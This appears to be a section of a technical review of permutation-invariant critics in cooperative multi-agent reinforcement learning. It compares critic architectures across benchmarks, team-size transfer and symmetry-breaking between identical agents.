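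The theorem does not cover the algorithm used in most of these tests. Li and colleagues ran every comparison with 15 or more agents on MADDPG because they found that it learned faster than PPO in larger teams, regardless of the critic. They used PPO in the smaller teams, but with an ordinary MLP as the policy network instead of the invariant one in the theorem. The ordinary policy network makes it easier to judge the critics, since it leaves the critic as the main difference between the methods.

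They also gave all the critics about the same number of parameters, so the MLP critic had to be much narrower in large teams:

| Agents | Units per layer, MLP critic | Units per layer, Deep Sets critic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 138 | 190 |
| 6 | 187 | 205 |
| 15 | 75 | 187 |
| 30 | 42 | 187 |
| 200 | 7 | 187 |

With 200 agents, the MLP critic compresses 6,200 numbers into seven units, so it would probably do badly even if agent order didn't matter. Liu and colleagues instead kept the width at 128 units, which meant that with 100 agents the MLP critic had nine times as many parameters as PIC.

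Neither comparison is completely fair, but they are biased in different ways. The MLP critic did worse than the invariant critic both when it had the same width and many more parameters, and when it had the same number of parameters and was much narrower. A simple difference in size therefore can't explain both results. Li and colleagues also varied the size of the critics in tests with three agents, and the Deep Sets critic outperformed PIC's graph network while using fewer parameters.

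The learning rate is harder to rule out as an explanation. Liu and colleagues used 0.01 for every critic, as did Li and colleagues in their MADDPG experiments. In their PPO experiments, Li and colleagues searched for the best rate for each type of critic and chose 0.001 for Deep Sets and 0.0001 for both the MLP critic and the graph network. Those rates may not suit MADDPG, but the tenfold difference shows that a single rate can favour one critic over another. *TANDEM* (2026), which studies how to combine centralised and decentralised critics, trains its MADDPG baseline with a critic rate of 0.001. A better-tuned MLP critic might have narrowed the gap in the large teams.

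All of these comparisons also use the particle environment, where the team's value depends mostly on distances. PIC's large gains may not carry over to tasks where exploration or partial observability is the main obstacle.

### HPN's results in StarCraft and football

HPN has the most impressive benchmark results of any method here, but most of them come from using it in the networks that choose actions. In StarCraft, Hao and colleagues put HPN into the agents' individual Q-networks and left the mixing networks of QMIX and VDN unchanged. They trained for 10 million steps on eight scenarios rated hard or super hard in the benchmark, with five runs each. HPN-QMIX won 100% of its test battles in almost all of these scenarios.

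Hao and colleagues also measured sample efficiency directly in these experiments. They report that HPN reduced the steps needed to win 80% of battles with five marines against six "by a factor of 1/4". This most likely means HPN needed a quarter of the steps, though it could mean a quarter fewer. They found the same reduction with QMIX and VDN.

HPN's larger network doesn't explain the result. In this scenario, a standard agent network has about 30,000 parameters and HPN has 73,000. Hao and colleagues enlarged the standard network to 110,000 parameters, and QMIX did worse with it. With VDN, the enlarged network helped in two of three scenarios but still performed worse than HPN in all three.

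Invariance alone didn't produce these gains either. When Hao and colleagues used Deep Sets or a graph network in QMIX's agents, the agents ignored the order of the units they saw but did worse than with plain QMIX. They attribute this to the shared encoder. Another cause is that StarCraft agents have actions such as "attack enemy 3". If the network's output is the same for every ordering of the enemies, the value it gives that action can't depend on which enemy is number 3.

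An ablation in the same paper supports this explanation. The Deep Sets version outperformed plain QMIX once it had an output layer that reorders the attack values along with the enemies. Full HPN did better still, so the encoder also mattered. A team critic doesn't need that layer, so the poor results of Deep Sets agents are not evidence against Deep Sets critics.

Results on the other benchmarks are similar. On SMACv2, HPN-VDN learned faster than VDN and won more often in three scenarios with five units per side, one for each of the game's races. This is stronger evidence than a high score on the original benchmark, because SMACv2 randomises its battles. However, Hao and colleagues made the task easier by letting agents see in all directions instead of only within a cone.

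HPN-QMIX was also tested on two football drills: an attack by three players against one defender and a goalkeeper, and a difficult counterattack. Its average win rate over five runs was higher than that of QMIX or of CDS, a method that encourages agents to behave differently from each other. The SMACv2 and football results are learning curves without tables of scores, and both concern the agents' networks.

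Only the experiments with MADDPG clearly put HPN in a centralised critic. Hao and colleagues built it into PIC's published code and tested cooperative navigation with 6, 100 and 200 agents and predator-prey with three. HPN did better than PIC, the plain MLP critic and the MLP critic with shuffled data, again with five runs per method. Since PIC is invariant too, HPN's lead over it probably comes from its more expressive encoder. Hao and colleagues don't report this test with equal parameter counts.

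### Recent experiments that change only the critic

Few papers from 2025 or 2026 change only the critic. Sinha and colleagues did so in their work on epidemics and rumours in networks, comparing STACCA's full critic with a version that had only graph attention and with an MLP critic. The MLP critic did worst. Adding attention between all agents to the graph layers improved the results further, especially for rumours.

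This is the best recent support for the earlier findings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of invariance. The graph layers also give the critic information about which agents are neighbours, which is useful when an infection spreads between neighbours. The mixer comparison by Park and colleagues has a similar weakness, since the new mixer differed from QMIX's in size and structure as well as in symmetry.

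A related experiment on messages between agents shows how much the form of an invariant network can matter. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* cites a comparison of three ways to combine the messages an agent receives. Encoding each message with an MLP and adding the results worked substantially better than either joining the messages in a fixed order or averaging the raw messages before an MLP. Adding and averaging both ignore order, but averaging the raw messages loses more information.

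Other recent work suggests that an MLP critic can be a weak baseline for reasons unrelated to order. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) uses recorded data to train teams of agents that control different parts of a simulated robot. It got better and more stable results on all of its datasets with separate Q-values for each agent than with a centralised MLP critic. The paper suggests that a shallow MLP can't extract patterns of coordination from the long input a centralised critic receives. If so, almost any structure that breaks up the input might help, whether or not it makes the critic invariant.

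Newer critics also tend to be larger. *TANDEM* uses a two-layer transformer with about 262,000 weights in its attention and feed-forward layers. Its MAPPO baseline uses an MLP critic with 64 units per layer, which has 4,096 weights between its two hidden layers and 64 for each input number. Comparing the two can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of size. *TANDEM* also uses the same transformer critic in another baseline, COMA, so that comparison holds the network's basic design constant.

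An MLP critic can still be the best choice in a small system. *Dual-Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Handover Optimization* (2026) compares critics with the same centralised input for controlling how phones switch between eight mobile network cells. A plain MLP critic did better than QMIX's mixer and a more general mixing network, mainly because learning with the mixers was much less stable. The comparison did not include an invariant critic.

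## Does an invariant critic work for teams of a different size?

A critic that combines its agents' encodings by pooling or attention has the same weights for five agents as for ten, so it can run on either team. But its estimates may not be accurate for both, and even an accurate critic doesn't guarantee that the trained agents will cooperate well in a team of a new size.

### Running, estimating and acting at a new size

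An MLP critic has a maximum team size, but it can accept smaller teams if zeros fill the empty input slots. If a slot stays empty throughout training, its first-layer weights never change, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to its input. If a larger team later fills that slot, the critic processes the added agent's input with weights that still have their random starting values.

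A network that ignores agent order can still depend on team size. For one of the StarCraft races, Park and colleagues list 98,311 parameters for HPN-VDN in battles of five against five and 99,271 in battles of 20 against 20. The count rises by 64 for each added agent, as it would if the network had a separate input for each agent's ID number. HPN-QMIX grows from 134,056 parameters to 292,936 because of its mixing network. SPECTra with its own mixer has 72,582 parameters at every team size.

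Accurate estimates at a new team size matter only during training, since trained agents act without the critic. They matter when a team grows and then trains further, when a curriculum moves from small teams to large ones, and when agents die or join during an episode. If one of five agents dies in a step, the temporal-difference target for the five-agent state includes the critic's estimate for the four survivors, discounted by γ. With γ = 0.95, an estimate that is 3 too high makes the target 2.85 too high.

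A critic's errors are worse when they change which action looks best. A critic that predicts half the correct value in every situation does little harm, because it still ranks the joint actions correctly and can push the policies in a useful direction while it adjusts to the new scale.

Policies must transfer to a different team size separately from the critic, because they have their own networks and inputs. A policy that works well in a small team may cause congestion in a large one, no matter how accurate the critic was during training.

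### What happens to the pooled code

Suppose a critic trains on teams of five agents, and each agent's code is a single number that averages 1. The sum of a team's codes is usually close to 5, and in training it stays between 4 and 6. Each agent contributes 2 to the team's value, so the correct value for a team of five is about 10. With ten similar agents, the codes sum to about 10, far outside the range the critic trained on.

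The table shows four critics that are all correct for five agents. Here z is the sum of the codes, m is their mean and n is the number of agents.

| Critic | Estimate for 5 agents | Estimate for 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, with ρ(z) = 2z | 10 | 20 |
| Sum, with ρ(z) = 2z up to z = 6 and 12 above it | 10 | 12 |
| Mean, with ρ(m) = 10m | 10 | 10 |
| Mean and team size, with ρ(m, n) = 2nm | 10 | 20 |

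If rewards add up over agents, the correct value for ten agents is 20. The two sum critics agree on every sum in the training data, so no amount of five-agent data can show which is right. The mean critic's input stays at 1, well within the range it was trained on, but its estimate stays at 10, half the correct value.

If the team's reward is an average over agents, the correct value for ten agents is 10, and the mean critic is right. In a crowded warehouse, the value might be 15, because extra robots deliver more shelves but also block each other. No pooling method can determine that value without data from larger teams.

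The output of max pooling also changes with team size, though usually less than the sum does. If codes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest of five is 0.83 on average and the largest of ten is 0.91. PIC's graph layer divides its sum over teammates by n, so the codes it outputs hardly change with team size. If every input code is 1 and the weights are those from the earlier example (2 for an agent's own code and 1 for each teammate's), the layer gives 2.8 for five agents and 2.9 for ten.

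With attention, a critic that learned to pick out one agent in a small team gives that agent less weight as the team grows, unless training makes the attention scores larger. Suppose the important agent has a score of 3 and every other agent has a score of 0. In a team of n agents, the important one gets a weight of e³/(e³ + n − 1), which is 0.83 with five agents, 0.69 with ten and 0.29 with fifty.

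### When one function can serve every size

A Deep Sets function trained on n agents extends automatically to another number of agents, because the same φ and ρ still apply. Xu and colleagues raise the general question of how this extension relates to the original function, but leave it open. The two sum critics in the table show that functions that agree at five agents can differ at ten, so training on one team size doesn't determine a critic's values at another.

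Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, give conditions under which the outputs at different sizes are related. They first define which small inputs count as equivalent to which large ones. One option is to duplicate every element, so that {1, 4} is equivalent to {1, 1, 4, 4}. Another is to add elements that contain only zeros.

A family of functions is compatible if it gives equivalent inputs the same output. Mean pooling is compatible with duplication, and sum pooling is compatible with added zeros if φ maps a zero record to a zero code. If the functions are also continuous across sizes, in a formally defined sense, then a small input and a large input that nearly match get similar outputs. Levin and colleagues prove that this continuity bounds the error at new sizes.

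But the equivalence has to fit the task. Adding zeros suits a team in which an absent agent contributes nothing, while duplication suits a large population whose reward depends on the proportion of agents in each situation. Cooperative navigation fits duplication only loosely, because an exact copy of an agent would stand in the same place as the original and collide with it. The theory therefore answers part of Xu and colleagues' question by showing that the extension is reliable if the true values follow the same equivalence as the network. The architecture can't guarantee this, because it depends on the task.

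### Team size, reward scale and mixed training

Giving the critic the number of agents as an extra input helps only if team size varies in training. If every training team has five agents, the input is always 5 and the critic can't learn how team size affects returns.

*PC3D* (Akman and Kucharski, 2026) studies teams whose size varies between episodes and makes team size an optional input to two kinds of invariant critic. After a search over settings for three tasks, Akman and Kucharski used this input in four of the six combinations of critic and task. The plain mean-pooling critic did not use it in cooperative navigation, although the number of landmarks rose with the number of agents. Since each agent observed only its three nearest landmarks and teammates, its observation may have given the critic some indirect evidence about team size.

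Normalising rewards can also keep values on one scale. *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Long, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) does this in a version of cooperative navigation where N agents try to occupy N food locations. Each occupied location earns the team 6/N per step, so a team that covers every location earns 6 per step whether it has three agents or 24.

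For a fixed team size, dividing all rewards by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes each agent's contribution smaller. Covering one more location adds 2 to the reward with three agents and 0.25 with 24, so the critic has to detect a smaller difference. When one network trains on several team sizes, the division also changes how much each size influences training.

Training on mixed team sizes lets the critic learn directly how value depends on team size. In the last stage of their navigation training, Akman and Kucharski used teams of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 agents, and chose the largest teams most often. Teams of 3, 5 and 7 then test whether the agents can handle sizes between those in training, and teams of 9 and 10 whether they can handle larger ones.

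### Growing the team in stages

Long and colleagues' method, Evolutionary Population Curriculum (EPC), transfers both critics and policies to a larger team. It trains a small team with MADDPG, doubles the team by copying every agent, and then continues training.

Each agent has an attention critic that applies the same encoder to every agent's observation and action, so its output, unlike that of MAAC's critic, doesn't depend on the order of the other agents. A second attention step inside the encoder handles the growing number of agents and objects in each observation. The copied agents start out identical but can diverge because they don't share parameters.

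EPC also selects among several teams. In the food task it keeps three sets of agents, combines them into six larger teams, trains all six and keeps the best three. Long and colleagues compared this with a plain curriculum, which copies one team without selection, and with attention networks trained from scratch at the final size. Training on the food task started with three agents for 50,000 episodes, then ran for 20,000 episodes each time the number of agents doubled.

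| Agents | MADDPG | Attention, from scratch | Plain curriculum | EPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.1 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 17.0 | 49.4 | 58.0 | 63.7 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 49.5 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| 24 | 10.3 | 33.4 | 50.0 | 59.5 |

The plain curriculum has the same architecture as the attention networks trained from scratch, so comparing the two gives the best evidence that the copied networks were useful. With 24 agents, the curriculum raised the reward by half and the share of food locations covered from 27% to 56%. EPC covered only slightly more, 57%, so its higher reward probably came from fewer collisions.

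Part of EPC's lead comes from keeping the best of several training runs, which already gave it a higher score with three agents, before any transfer. The stated episode counts also appear to cover only one set of agents. If so, EPC used much more experience in total than the plain curriculum.

A curriculum doesn't help at every size. In a game where wolves chase sheep, each set of wolves played against sheep trained with EPC. With four wolves and six sheep, wolves from the plain curriculum scored 2.0, compared with 2.6 for attention networks trained from scratch. With 16 wolves and 24 sheep, the curriculum wolves scored 47.6 and the attention networks scored 32.9.

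Long and colleagues also doubled the largest teams once more and tested only the policies, without further training. EPC's agents did best, but the scores don't measure how much performance fell at the new size, because they are normalised to give the best method 1 and the worst 0.

### Transferring a mixing network

Park and colleagues transferred SPECTra's agent networks and mixing network from five-against-five battles to ten-against-ten battles. In one test, both battles used the Protoss race. In another, the agents trained as Terran and then played as Zerg, which has different units. The paper reports good results in both tests, but only as learning curves, without win rates.

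The curriculum experiment is easier to interpret because it keeps the total amount of training fixed. SPECTra did better when it trained for 30% of its steps on five-against-five battles and 70% on the larger target battles than when it trained only on the target battles. Training with small teams therefore helped more than the same number of steps with large ones, at least early in training. The experiment transferred the agent networks and the mixer together, so it can't show how much the mixer contributed.

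The mixer's estimates may not have been accurate immediately after the move. Suppose every individual Q-value and mixing weight is 1, the biases are 0, and the second layer produces a single number. With five agents, each of the five hidden values is 5, so the team value is 25. With ten agents, each of the ten hidden values is 10, so the team value is 100. Doubling the team quadruples the estimate, but the correct value would only double even if the agents' rewards added up.

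The agents can still act sensibly at first, because they choose actions from their individual Q-values and don't use the mixer. Further training can then correct the mixer's scale. Dividing each sum by the number of agents would keep the estimate at 1 for both teams in this example.

SPECTra also learned well in battles of 20 against 20, with about a quarter of HPN-QMIX's parameters. Its networks trained directly on these battles, so the results show that the architecture can train at that size, but they don't show that a trained network transfers to a different team size.

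### Learning several sizes at once

Randomised entity-wise factorisation (REFIL) trains one set of networks on all team sizes. Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) motivate it with a football example in *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An attacker who has got past the defence needs to beat only the goalkeeper, which is much the same in five-a-side and eleven-a-side matches. A network that can ignore the other players can therefore reuse what it learned at one team size when it plays at another.

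REFIL adds attention to QMIX's agent networks and mixer. It then trains them with an additional task:

1. Divide all agents and other entities at random into two groups for the episode.

2. For each agent, compute one value using only entities in its own group and another using only entities outside it.

3. Mix these 2n values into a team value and train it towards the same target as the ordinary team value.

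The total loss is (1 − λ) times the ordinary loss plus λ times the loss from the random groups. With λ = 1, the agents learned nothing significant, probably because their targets and actions still depended on the full situation.

Iqbal and colleagues tested REFIL in three sets of StarCraft battles with three to eight agents per side, using six training runs per method. REFIL did better than all the baselines, including the same attention networks without random groups. Replacing attention with mean pooling gave poor results, and max pooling was slightly worse, even though the networks had similar numbers of parameters. Replacing the mixer with a plain sum also hurt performance.

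These results show that one agent network and one mixer can work for several team sizes. All of the sizes appeared in training, so the experiment doesn't test whether the mixer's estimates or the agents' behaviour extend to a ninth agent.

### Does the invariant critic produce policies that transfer?

Akman and Kucharski's 2026 experiment comes closest to answering this question directly. They trained shared recurrent policies on mixed team sizes and varied the critic. IPPO has no centralised critic. MAPPO has an MLP critic that masks empty agent slots, and PIC-MAPPO replaces it with a critic that averages the agents' encodings. Their own method, PC3D, adds attention and passes some of the critic's information to the policies.

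The table gives average returns over five runs for teams larger than any in training. The tasks are cooperative navigation with 9 and 10 agents, a foraging game with 7 and 8, and a robot warehouse with 9 and 10. Higher returns are better, and the foraging returns are multiplied by 100.

| Method | Navigation | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | −103.4 ± 2.6 | 8.24 ± 0.6 | 6.17 ± 3.0 |
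| MAPPO, masked MLP critic | −86.1 ± 1.7 | 7.91 ± 0.8 | 2.77 ± 1.6 |
| PIC-MAPPO, mean-pooling critic | −84.4 ± 1.3 | 8.40 ± 1.1 | 5.67 ± 2.8 |
| PC3D | −79.2 ± 1.5 | 8.98 ± 0.1 | 7.73 ± 2.7 |

The mean-pooling critic produced better policies than the MLP critic in all three tasks, but the difference was small in navigation and foraging. In the warehouse, it doubled the MLP critic's return. It still didn't beat IPPO there, although the variation between runs is too large to rank the two. IPPO had its own search for settings, while PIC-MAPPO reused most of the settings chosen for the MLP critic, which may have hurt its performance.

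The invariant critic seems to have helped the agents more with learning than with adapting to new team sizes. In the warehouse, PIC-MAPPO's return was 2.1 times MAPPO's on the team sizes used in training (2.30 against 1.07), and the ratio was almost the same on larger teams. In navigation, the invariant critic reduced the penalty by 1% on the training sizes and 2% on the larger ones.

PC3D tries to improve the policies' adaptation directly. Its critic summarises the team in a few vectors and uses them to compute a context for each agent. The policy learns to predict this context from the agent's own history, and uses the prediction to adjust its behaviour after training, when the critic is no longer used. Without this training on the critic's contexts, the return on larger teams fell from 7.73 to 6.14 in the warehouse and from −79.2 to −80.7 in navigation. The return barely changed in foraging,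 so PC3D's gain there must come from something else, such as its attention critic or larger policy network.

### Copying policies without a centralised critic

Two other studies from 2026 show that policies can transfer without an invariant critic. In *Post-Training Policy Replication*, Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) trained four agents, each with its own Q-network, to collect objects on a grid. Each network received a single map of all nearby agents instead of one map per agent, so its input had the same shape for any team size. The researchers then copied one agent's network to every member of a new team.

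In a team of five, the copies earned 140.3 per episode without further training, compared with 145.6 for five agents trained together from scratch. In a team of three, they earned 116.1, compared with 103.1 for the three-agent baseline. But that baseline was trained for 10,000 episodes and the copied network for 30,000, so the higher reward doesn't show that training with four agents prepares agents better for a team of three. Takahagi and colleagues warn that a matching input shape doesn't guarantee good coordination.

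When the five-agent team started from the best of the four networks, 5,000 episodes of further training gave a better result than 50,000 episodes from scratch. The paper therefore claims a 90% saving, but this leaves out the 30,000 episodes used to train the original network. Including them, the saving is 30% for a single new team, and it approaches 90% only if many teams reuse the same network. The reward peaked at 161.4 after 20,000 episodes of retraining and fell to 150.0 after 50,000.

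In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hypernetwork-based policies kept their performance without retraining as the number of agents changed. The hypernetwork learned a range of behaviours, and a larger team drew more of them. Copied policies from two other methods either failed to improve or got worse.

Comparing such results requires knowing how much training took place at the new size. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that claims of generalisation often leave unclear whether the agents succeeded immediately, after fine-tuning or after complete retraining. Only an evaluation without further training tests the transferred policy alone. To test a critic in the same way, researchers would have to freeze it, run it on teams of a new size, and compare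 its estimates with the returns those teams collect.

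## What happens when agents differ or must act differently?

If a team contains fast and slow robots, a critic that treats them all alike gives wrong values, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the same landmark. Labeling each robot's type in the critic's input easily solves this problem. When identical agents need to take different actions, the problem comes from their policies, and an invariant critic can still value the task exactly.

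### Teams with several types of agent

In a team of four fast and four slow agents, swapping two agents of the same type doesn't change the situation, but swapping a fast agent with a slow one usually does. The value should therefore be the same for the 4! × 4! = 576 orderings that keep each type in its own places, but not for all 8! = 40,320. Li and colleagues point out that mixed teams still have invariance within each group.

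When agents are of different types, a critic can pool each type separately and join the results. It is simpler to add the type to each agent's record and use an ordinary invariant critic. Swapping two complete records then swaps the types as well, so the rewards and transitions are symmetric under the swap. For example, the critic gives a team with a fast agent at position 2 and a slow one at position 5 the same value whichever agent is listed first, but it can give a different value to a team with the slow agent at 2 and the fast one at 5.

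Liu and colleagues add group attributes to PIC by giving each group a tag of two numbers, which all its members share. The numbers start at random values, and training adjusts them along with the network's weights. With 128 units in the first layer, the tags add only 512 weights, because each of the layer's two weight matrices gains two rows.

A shared encoder can use a tag to separate information about different types of agents. Suppose the tag t is 1 for fast agents and 0 for slow ones, and all positions x are between 0 and 1. A unit that computes ReLU(x + t − 1) outputs x for a fast agent and 0 for a slow one. A second unit, ReLU(x − t), outputs 0 for a fast agent and x for a slow one. Summing each unit's outputs over the team gives separate totals for the fast and slow agents' positions.

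Liu and colleagues tested the tags in a version of cooperative navigation in which half the agents are small and fast and half are big and slow. The team has to cover one landmark per agent, and it receives a large penalty when a small agent hits a big one.

| Agents | MLP critic | MLP critic, shuffled data | PIC with type tags | Cut in penalty, PIC against plain MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −100.7 | −99.0 | −83.8 | 17% |
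| 8 | −398.3 | −683.2 | −398.3 | unclear |
| 16 | −3,410 | −3,479 | −1,826 | 46% |
| 30 | −12,944 | −12,812 | −6,293 | 51% |
| 100 | −121,563 | −130,028 | −94,324 | 22% |

The row for eight agents probably contains an error, because the plain MLP critic and PIC have identical scores to two decimal places, both on this measure and on the score of the best single policy. The paper's significance test suggests that PIC's score is right and the plain MLP critic's entry is a copy of it. As in ordinary cooperative navigation, the differences in the test match those between PIC and the MLP critic with shuffled data. For eight agents the test gives a difference of 286, close to the 285 between PIC's score (−398.3) and that critic's (−683.2). The plain MLP critic's true score can't be recovered from the test.

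Apart from that row, the gains resemble those in teams of identical agents and are largest at medium team sizes. The results show that PIC works in mixed teams, but not how much the tags contribute, because Liu and colleagues did not run PIC without them. The agents' observations include their own velocities, which may already reveal which agents are fast.

Connecting each agent only to its two nearest neighbours reduced performance more in this task than it did with identical agents. With 16 agents, the restricted version's best policy scored −2,635, compared with −1,820 for the complete graph and −3,406 for the MLP critic. The restricted version therefore kept about half of the complete graph's improvement over the MLP critic, whereas it kept 96% with 15 identical agents.

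### Type tags and identity tags

All agents of one type share a type tag, but each agent has an identity tag of its own. Identity tags let the critic represent any difference between agents, including differences that the designers didn't know about, but they give up the saving from symmetry. For five agents with 100 possible values each, the number of distinct situations is:

| Tags | Situations | Reduction factor |
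|---|---|---|
| None | 91,962,520 | 108.7 |
| Type tags, with two fast and three slow agents | 867,085,000 | 11.5 |
| Identity tags | 10,000,000,000 | 1 |

A critic with identity tags may still learn faster than an MLP critic, because it passes every agent through the same encoder and can learn to give the tags little weight. But nothing guarantees this, and if the team grows, the new agents will have tags that the critic has never trained on.

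If designers can measure how the agents differ, they can put that measurement in each agent's record. A robot's top speed, for example, can replace a type tag, and a critic trained on robots with speeds of 1 and 2 has some basis for estimating the value of a team that includes a robot with speed 1.5.

### Agents that are almost the same

Robots of the same model differ slightly because of wear or calibration. Giving the critic identity tags would discard a symmetry that nearly holds, though omitting them introduces a small error. *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yardim and He, 2024) bounds the effect of ignoring such differences in games where each of N agents pursues its own reward, between 0 and 1 per step.

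One approach replaces the real game with a symmetric one by averaging the rewards and transitions over all agents and all orderings. Two numbers measure how far the real game is from this average. α is the largest difference in any agent's transition probabilities, summed over the possible next states, and β is the largest difference in any agent's reward. If half the agents earn 0.5 in a situation where the other half earn 0.6, the average is 0.55 and β is at least 0.05.

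Yardim and He prove that an equilibrium policy for the averaged game, extended to an infinite population, is nearly an equilibrium in the real one. The most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone is of the order of

1/√N + α + β.

With 10,000 agents the first term is 0.01, so even small differences between agents can matter more than the finite size of the team. Temporal-difference learning on data from the real game also provably estimates values in the averaged game up to a small bias. The result supports using one symmetric critic for nearly identical agents, but the bound concerns selfish agents' incentives and doesn't directly measure how much reward a cooperative team loses.

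A network can also learn how much symmetry to use. McClellan, Brothers and colleagues (2025), in *PEnGUiN*, do this for rotations and reflections. Each agent combines two kinds of message from every teammate. One kind uses distances, which stay the same when the whole scene rotates, and the other uses raw coordinates:

mᵢ = α × (sum of distance messages) + (1 − α) × (sum of coordinate messages)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the agent's features, such as its position and type. At α = 1 the layer respects rotations exactly, and at α = 0 it is an ordinary graph layer. Neither sum depends on the order of the teammates, so changing α doesn't relax the symmetry between agents.

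In one test of PEnGUiN, agents lost reward whenever they entered the upper-right quarter of the map. Networks with full rotational symmetry had done well in the original tasks but did much worse with this penalty, while PEnGUiN still performed well. In a chasing task, PEnGUiN learned lower values of α inside the penalised quarter. The policy and value networks both used the new layers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the critic's contribution.

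The same blend could in principle apply to agent order. One set of messages would leave out the identity tags and the other would include them, so the critic could rely on the tags only where the agents differ. McClellan and colleagues didn't test this.

### Identical agents that must take different actions

Suppose two identical agents each choose action 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the XOR game. The correct Q-values are symmetric, and a Deep Sets critic can compute them exactly from the sum of the two actions:

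Q = 1 − |a₁ + a₂ − 1|

The agents can still fail. If they share a policy and have identical observations, each chooses action 1 with the same probability p. They choose independently, so the probability that their actions differ is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The expected reward is at most 1/2, reached at p = 1/2, although a team whose agents take fixed, different actions earns 1. A better critic can't raise this limit, because it holds for every value of p.

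Fu and colleagues prove that methods that mix individual values, such as VDN and QMIX, can't represent Q-values for which (0, 1) and (1, 0) are the two best joint actions. If agent 1's individual value is higher for action 0, agent 1 must take action 0 in every best joint action, so (1, 0) can't be as good as (0, 1). If agent 1's two values are equal, its choice can't affect the team value. A centralised critic doesn't have this limitation, since it receives both actions together.

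The loss from sharing a policy can grow quickly with team size. Fu and colleagues study n agents that each choose one of n actions, where the team earns a reward of 1 only if every agent chooses a different action, as when each robot has to pick its own landmark. The best shared policy chooses uniformly at random and succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ, which is 0.5 for two agents, 0.094 for four and 0.0004 for ten.

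*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with n agents, in which a shared policy can earn only 2/2ⁿ of the best possible reward. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose one action and the second half all choose the other, and nothing otherwise. With two agents this is the XOR game, but with more agents the game is no longer symmetric. With four, for example, (0, 0, 1, 1) earns 1 and (0, 1, 0, 1) earns nothing. An invariant critic would get these values wrong unless each agent had a tag showing which half it was in.

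Identical observations are less common in tasks with continuous positions. In cooperative navigation, agents in different places observe different things, so one shared policy can send them to different landmarks. Agents in the XOR game can also settle into different roles if they play repeatedly and remember their own last actions. They can choose actions by coin toss until their actions differ, which takes two rounds on average, and then repeat those actions.

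### What breaks the tie

Training can settle on the coin toss because neither agent can improve on it alone. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers. The taxis receive a shared reward of 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If one taxi chooses its group by tossing a fair coin, the expected reward is 1.5 whatever the other does. They prove that in every symmetric game with a shared payoff, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone at a local optimum among symmetric policies.

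Changing both taxis' policies together can do better. If one taxi goes to work with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, the probability of serving different groups rises from 0.5 to 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Separate policies allow this change, but a shared policy gives both taxis the same probabilities when their observations are identical.

Agents that share a policy sometimes do better by acting alike. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. A shared policy produces exactly one b with probability at most 0.39, so always choosing a earns more on average.

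MADDPG and PIC improve continuous actions by following the gradient of Q, and the tie appears there as well. Let Q = (a₁ − a₂)², so that the agents earn more by choosing actions further apart. The gradients are

∂Q/∂a₁ = 2(a₁ − a₂) and ∂Q/∂a₂ = −2(a₁ − a₂).

Both gradients are zero when a₁ = a₂, so agents that choose the same action get no signal to choose different ones. The formula is the true Q, so the zero gradients aren't due to an error in the critic. More generally, if Q is smooth and symmetric, two agents with identical observations and actions have equal gradients.

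An MLP critic might give such agents unequal gradients by mistake. For example, if q = 3x₁ − x₂, the gradients with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 3 and −1. Unequal gradients could lead agents with their own policies to act differently, but agents that share a policy and observe the same thing would still choose the same action after every update.

With separate policies, the tie is unstable. Suppose the two actions differ by 0.01 because the networks started from different weights. With a step size of 0.01, each update moves each action away from the other by 2% of the gap, so the gap grows by 4% per step and passes 1 after 118 steps.

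Fu and colleagues study three ways to let agents act differently. The agents can have separate policy networks, or they can share a network that also receives an identity tag. They can also act in turn, with each agent observing earlier agents' actions. In the XOR game, the first agent then picks an action at random and the second picks the other one, even though both use the same network.

One test of tags and separate policies used Bridge, a grid game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a narrow bridge and have to cross it. One agent must wait for the other, but their observations are mirror images that the program converts to the same form. Over three runs, a plain shared policy scored −0.64. Tags and separate policies both scored −0.48, the best possible result.

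In StarCraft, identity tags raised the median win rate in nine of ten scenarios, including an increase from 35% to 89% when five marines fought six. Separate networks often did badly in larger teams, which Fu and colleagues attribute to model size. In one scenario, separate networks won 13% of battles, compared with 91% for the tagged policy. In football, separate networks had clearly higher win rates than the tagged policy in three of six drills.

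In these experiments, the tagged method gave the tag to both the policy and critic networks, and the method with separate policies also trained a separate critic for each agent. The StarCraft results therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the policies alone.

Acting in turn lets one policy learn several solutions. In the game with four agents and four actions, this policy found all 24 successful joint actions, while separate policies always converged on one. But agents then have to communicate their actions during play, and training can be slower in large teams.

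### How separate policies affect the critic

When agents follow different policies, the value can depend on their order, as in the earlier left–right example. An invariant critic without tags can't represent that dependence, so the critic's records should include any input that lets the policies treat agents differently. If the policies differ only between types, a type tag is enough.

| Policies | What distinguishes the agents | Can a V critic without tags be exact in a symmetric task? |
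|---|---|---|
| One shared policy | Only their observations and memories | Yes |
| One shared policy with identity tags | The tags | Not in general |
| Separate policies | The networks' weights | Not in general |
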